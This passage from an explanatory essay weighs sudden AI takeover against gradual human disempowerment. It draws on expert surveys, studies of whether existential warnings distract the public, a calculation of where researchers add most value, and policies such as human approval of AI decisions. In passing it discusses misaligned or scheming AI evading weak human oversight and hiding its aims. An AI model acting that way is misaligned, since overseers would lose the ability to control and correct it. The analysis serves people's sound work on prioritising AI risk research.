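Only the whimper is clearly undramatic. Even if everyone who answered "something else" had a quiet scenario in mind, quiet scenarios would total 43%. So the group didn't expect a quiet catastrophe, unless they imagined much of the misuse as quiet too.

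Individual answers varied widely around these averages. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (certain).

The survey is also old. It took place before ChatGPT existed and more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose control to AI systems that obey their owners, so anyone who already feared that would have had to choose "something else". The survey's wording also meant that a gradual failure that led to a sudden one was counted only as sudden.

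Researchers have rarely asked the question since. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, reports that nobody has good data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of interviews with researchers, takeover by an unaligned AI was the most common scenario, though some interviewees worried more about inequality, collapsing institutions or gradual disempowerment. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Because the question combined the two outcomes, the estimate doesn't show how many respondents expected a quiet ending. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment had a significant chance.

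The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), divides AI risk into 24 kinds. It surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as they were, and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

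| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power concentrated among those who control AI | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

Concentrated power is less dramatic than a weapon, but the experts rated it almost as dangerous. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the two, with 95% confidence intervals of 12–25% for concentrated power and 17–26% for dangerous capabilities.

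However, "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and a severe hurricane can cost that much. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period. The 2030 deadline also excludes declines that take decades. The study is good evidence that experts worry about undramatic harms, but it can't show how humanity would end.

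In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the chance of doom by 2100 much higher, at 70–80%. He defined doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only the total.

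Most of that figure depends on his values. Duvenaud expects competition to replace humans with beings that care about growth and little else. If he thought a future full of such beings was good, his estimate would fall to 5–10%. Two people who both accept his forecast could therefore differ by more than 60 percentage points on the chance of doom.

Duvenaud also thinks the most likely future combines both kinds of catastrophe, with an alignment failure or a faster takeover interrupting the gradual process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how institutions that depend on AI may protect people less well against a disaster, and how a disaster may make people hand over control faster.

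This overlap makes it harder to say which kind is likelier. Suppose that out of 100 catastrophes, 20 are purely sudden takeovers, 20 are purely gradual disempowerment, and 60 start as gradual disempowerment and end in a takeover. One person could say that 80 of them involve a takeover, and another that 80 involve gradual disempowerment. They would seem to disagree, even though they expected the same things to happen.

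### How many people work on each

Nobody seems to have published a count of the researchers, papers or money devoted to gradual disempowerment. The nearest figures are in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that for many other risks from advanced AI the number is "in the tens". It doesn't give separate figures for those other risks.

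The same nonprofit's profile of gradual disempowerment lists four organisations where someone might do relevant research. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group led the work on the original paper. The other three, Forethought Research, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities, also work on many other subjects. The short list suggests a small field, but it was meant to help job seekers and may leave people out.

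A 2020 survey offers older evidence that attention didn't match probability. The median respondent considered the scenario of a single hostile AI about as likely as each of the other four named scenarios, although the survey report noted that it had received far more scrutiny. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of its probability.

People in the field have begun to want effort divided differently, but not necessarily in favour of quiet scenarios. Of the 59 people surveyed before the 2026 summit, 43 wanted more effort on the danger of humans using AI to seize power. Respondents leaned slightly, on average, towards less effort on misaligned takeover, mainly because of those who expected advanced AI to arrive later. The organisers chose whom to invite, and one critic thought they favoured people with similar views.

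Whether gradual disempowerment is neglected also depends on whom we count as working on it. Duvenaud told Wiblin that it gets even less investment, relative to its importance, than ordinary research on loss of control. He added that it is less neglected in one sense, because part of the solution is better forecasting, coordination and government, and nobody opposes better institutions. Thousands of economists, election officials and anti-corruption campaigners already try to make institutions serve people, but very few of them ask what would happen if those institutions no longer needed human workers.

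The same problem affects accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh argues that her account could reconcile people who worry about present harms with those who worry about existential risk. If small harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, someone who reduces disinformation may also be reducing existential risk, whether or not they think of their work that way.

### Whether dramatic warnings distract people

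In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Four AI researchers responded in the Noema essay. They argued that making extinction a priority would take money and attention away from surveillance, disinformation and AI's effects on workers. Their reasons were that governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people copy each other in deciding what to pay attention to.

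They objected to ranking extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war because they considered it so unlikely. They didn't want research on extinction to stop, and they accepted that some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative AI, would help with present problems too.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The experiments tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public care less about AI's present harms.

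| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 1 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | May 21 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | June 13 | 4,800 in the United States |

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

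The warnings about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the warnings had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The adjusted p-value in the next table is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the many comparisons in the study. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

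| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential warnings | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the six differences supports the idea that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read the warnings thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. In every group of Study 3, people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

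This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about the claim in Noema, which was mostly about laws, research time and funding. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk as very worrying, but a parliament with limited time has to choose which to address. Eisensee and Strömberg's work on disaster relief shows that attention can be scarce in this way, since victims were less likely to get help when the news was full of something else. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones, which is a fair summary.

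The experiments also compared existential risks with immediate harms, not sudden catastrophes with gradual ones. To find out whether stories of takeover distract people from gradual disempowerment, researchers could show some participants a story about a takeover and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups to divide a fixed budget between the two dangers. Participants would then have to choose how much to give each danger at the expense of the other, which the experiments' rating scales did not require.

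Dramatic warnings may not attract much useful attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction hasn't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. AI researchers don't seem preoccupied with extinction either. In one survey, only 3% of them named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

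This undermines part of the case for moving attention away from dramatic scenarios, which assumes that those scenarios will get plenty of attention anyway. It may also be good news for people who worry about gradual disempowerment, because that scenario starts with jobs. But someone worried about their job may want retraining or a better pension, and could be satisfied with those while political influence continued to shift to AI.

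### What one more researcher would add

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the three claims fit together. Assume that the value of adding one researcher to a scenario equals the scenario's probability divided by the number of people already working on it.

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 5% |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 50 |
| Value of one more researcher | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

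One more researcher would do ten times as much good working on gradual disempowerment as on takeover, even though gradual disempowerment is only half as likely. If progress on it is also ten times as hard, that advantage disappears.

The calculation divides by the number of researchers because the first people in a field usually take the easiest and most useful problems. This division is exactly right if every doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress. If progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, the tenfold advantage would shrink to about 2.2. In very small fields, early researchers can also be less productive than later ones, because a lone researcher has nobody to point out mistakes.

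Even if the next researcher would do more good in the smaller field, that isn't a reason for everyone to switch, because each person who joins makes the field less neglected. In the next table, tractability means how much progress the same effort makes on gradual disempowerment compared with takeover. The last column divides all 1,050 people so that nobody could do more good by switching.

| Relative tractability | Value of the next researcher compared with takeover | Best division (takeover and gradual) |
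|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 times | 700 and 350 |
| Half | 5 times | 840 and 210 |
| One tenth | Equal | 1,000 and 50 |
| One hundredth | One tenth | about 1,045 and 5 |

With these numbers, most of the researchers would still work on takeover even if the two problems were equally tractable. The dispute is over whether a third of the field or hardly anyone should work on gradual disempowerment.

The result also depends on which researchers we count. If another 950 people who work on democracy and economic policy are already helping, gradual disempowerment has 1,000 researchers too. Even if both problems were equally tractable, one more researcher would then be worth half as much there as on takeover, instead of ten times as much.

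The calculation also treats both outcomes as equally bad, but some people think a world run by wise and kind AI systems could be good. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, doesn't count the loss of political control as an existential catastrophe if people can still make meaningful choices in their own lives. Someone who agreed, and who expected half of cases of gradual disempowerment to turn out that way, should use 2.5% in the calculation instead of 5%.

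Tractability is probably the weakest part of the case for working on gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud says it is "way harder to make progress on" than ordinary safety research, and 80,000 Hours says in its profile that the best interventions are unclear. Interventions are also harder to test, because nobody can rerun a country with a different constitution to see whether its citizens keep their influence, the way an engineer can test whether a new training method makes a model lie less.

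But a hard problem can have easy first steps. One *Gradual Disempowerment* coauthor has published a list of research projects and expects that a bright, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. Some of Duvenaud's collaborators want to create an index of how much influence people still have, which would require them to define influence precisely enough to measure it.

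Duvenaud is also working on a way to test forecasts of social change. He and a few others are training a language model only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. They can then ask it how likely a headline from 1940 is, check its answer against history, and improve their method. Once the method works on the past, they can apply it to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask about 2035. This could make forecasts depend less on who tells the best story. However, nothing in the 1930s resembled machines that could replace all human workers, so a method that predicted that decade well might still fail on the coming decade.

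### Policies that help with both

Some measures would help whether people lost control suddenly or gradually. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence AI has, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively and keeping AI systems understandable. The table compares some of these ideas with others from the wider debate.

| Measure | Against a sudden takeover | Against gradual disempowerment |
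|---|---|---|
| People must approve important decisions | An AI finds it harder to get weapons or infrastructure | People keep a role in running institutions |
| Hospitals and ministries practise working without AI | They can switch off a dangerous system | They can refuse a supplier's demands |
| Independent experts investigate AI incidents | They may find signs of hidden aims | They may find that nobody was really in charge |
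| Researchers learn to detect hidden aims | Very useful | Less useful if the AI obeys its owner |
| Governments tax AI revenue and share it | Little use | Useful while citizens can still influence the government |

Human approval only helps if the people giving it can refuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that approval may offer little protection if reviewers lack information, time, competence or authority. An official who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. Approval that quick might satisfy the law, but it wouldn't stop a scheming AI or give the public much influence.

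The two problems also compete less for people than the calculation suggests. Most of the 1,000 researchers in alignment and control probably have technical skills, while research on gradual disempowerment needs more historians, economists and political scientists. Duvenaud says he gave the interview partly to provoke such experts into doing a better job than he can. A foundation could pay an economist to study automated states without taking engineers away from work on takeover, though it would still have to find the money.

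### Where the priorities conflict

Better alignment can reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes this as a dilemma for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task. Misaligned AGI may take over, but obedient AGI gives whoever controls it more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with.

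Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and the chance that a small group uses AI to seize permanent power is 3%. Better alignment halves the takeover risk to 5%, but obedient AI is more useful to the group, so the risk of a power grab rises to 6%. The total falls by only 2 points, from 13% to 11%, although takeover risk fell by 5. If the risk of a power grab rose to 9% instead, the total would rise to 14%. Alignment work is therefore worth more if somebody also limits what the AI's owners can do, though this isn't a reason to build disobedient AI.

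Governments face a similar choice over who may have powerful AI. If only three companies can build it, inspectors have only three to watch for signs of a takeover. But everyone else then depends on those three, so citizens and smaller firms have less influence. The essay in Noema argues that limits on publishing AI models might help prevent a rogue AI but could also make it harder to keep the industry transparent and prevent monopolies.

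Cappelen and colleagues note that different hopes for survival call for different responses to accidents. Someone who thinks only a ban on more powerful AI can save humanity should be ready to use each accident to win support for a ban. Someone who relies on monitoring and control should try to prevent accidents altogether. These plans conflict, because preventing accidents leaves fewer of them to help make the case for a ban. Neither plan works well against gradual disempowerment, which may never involve an accident.
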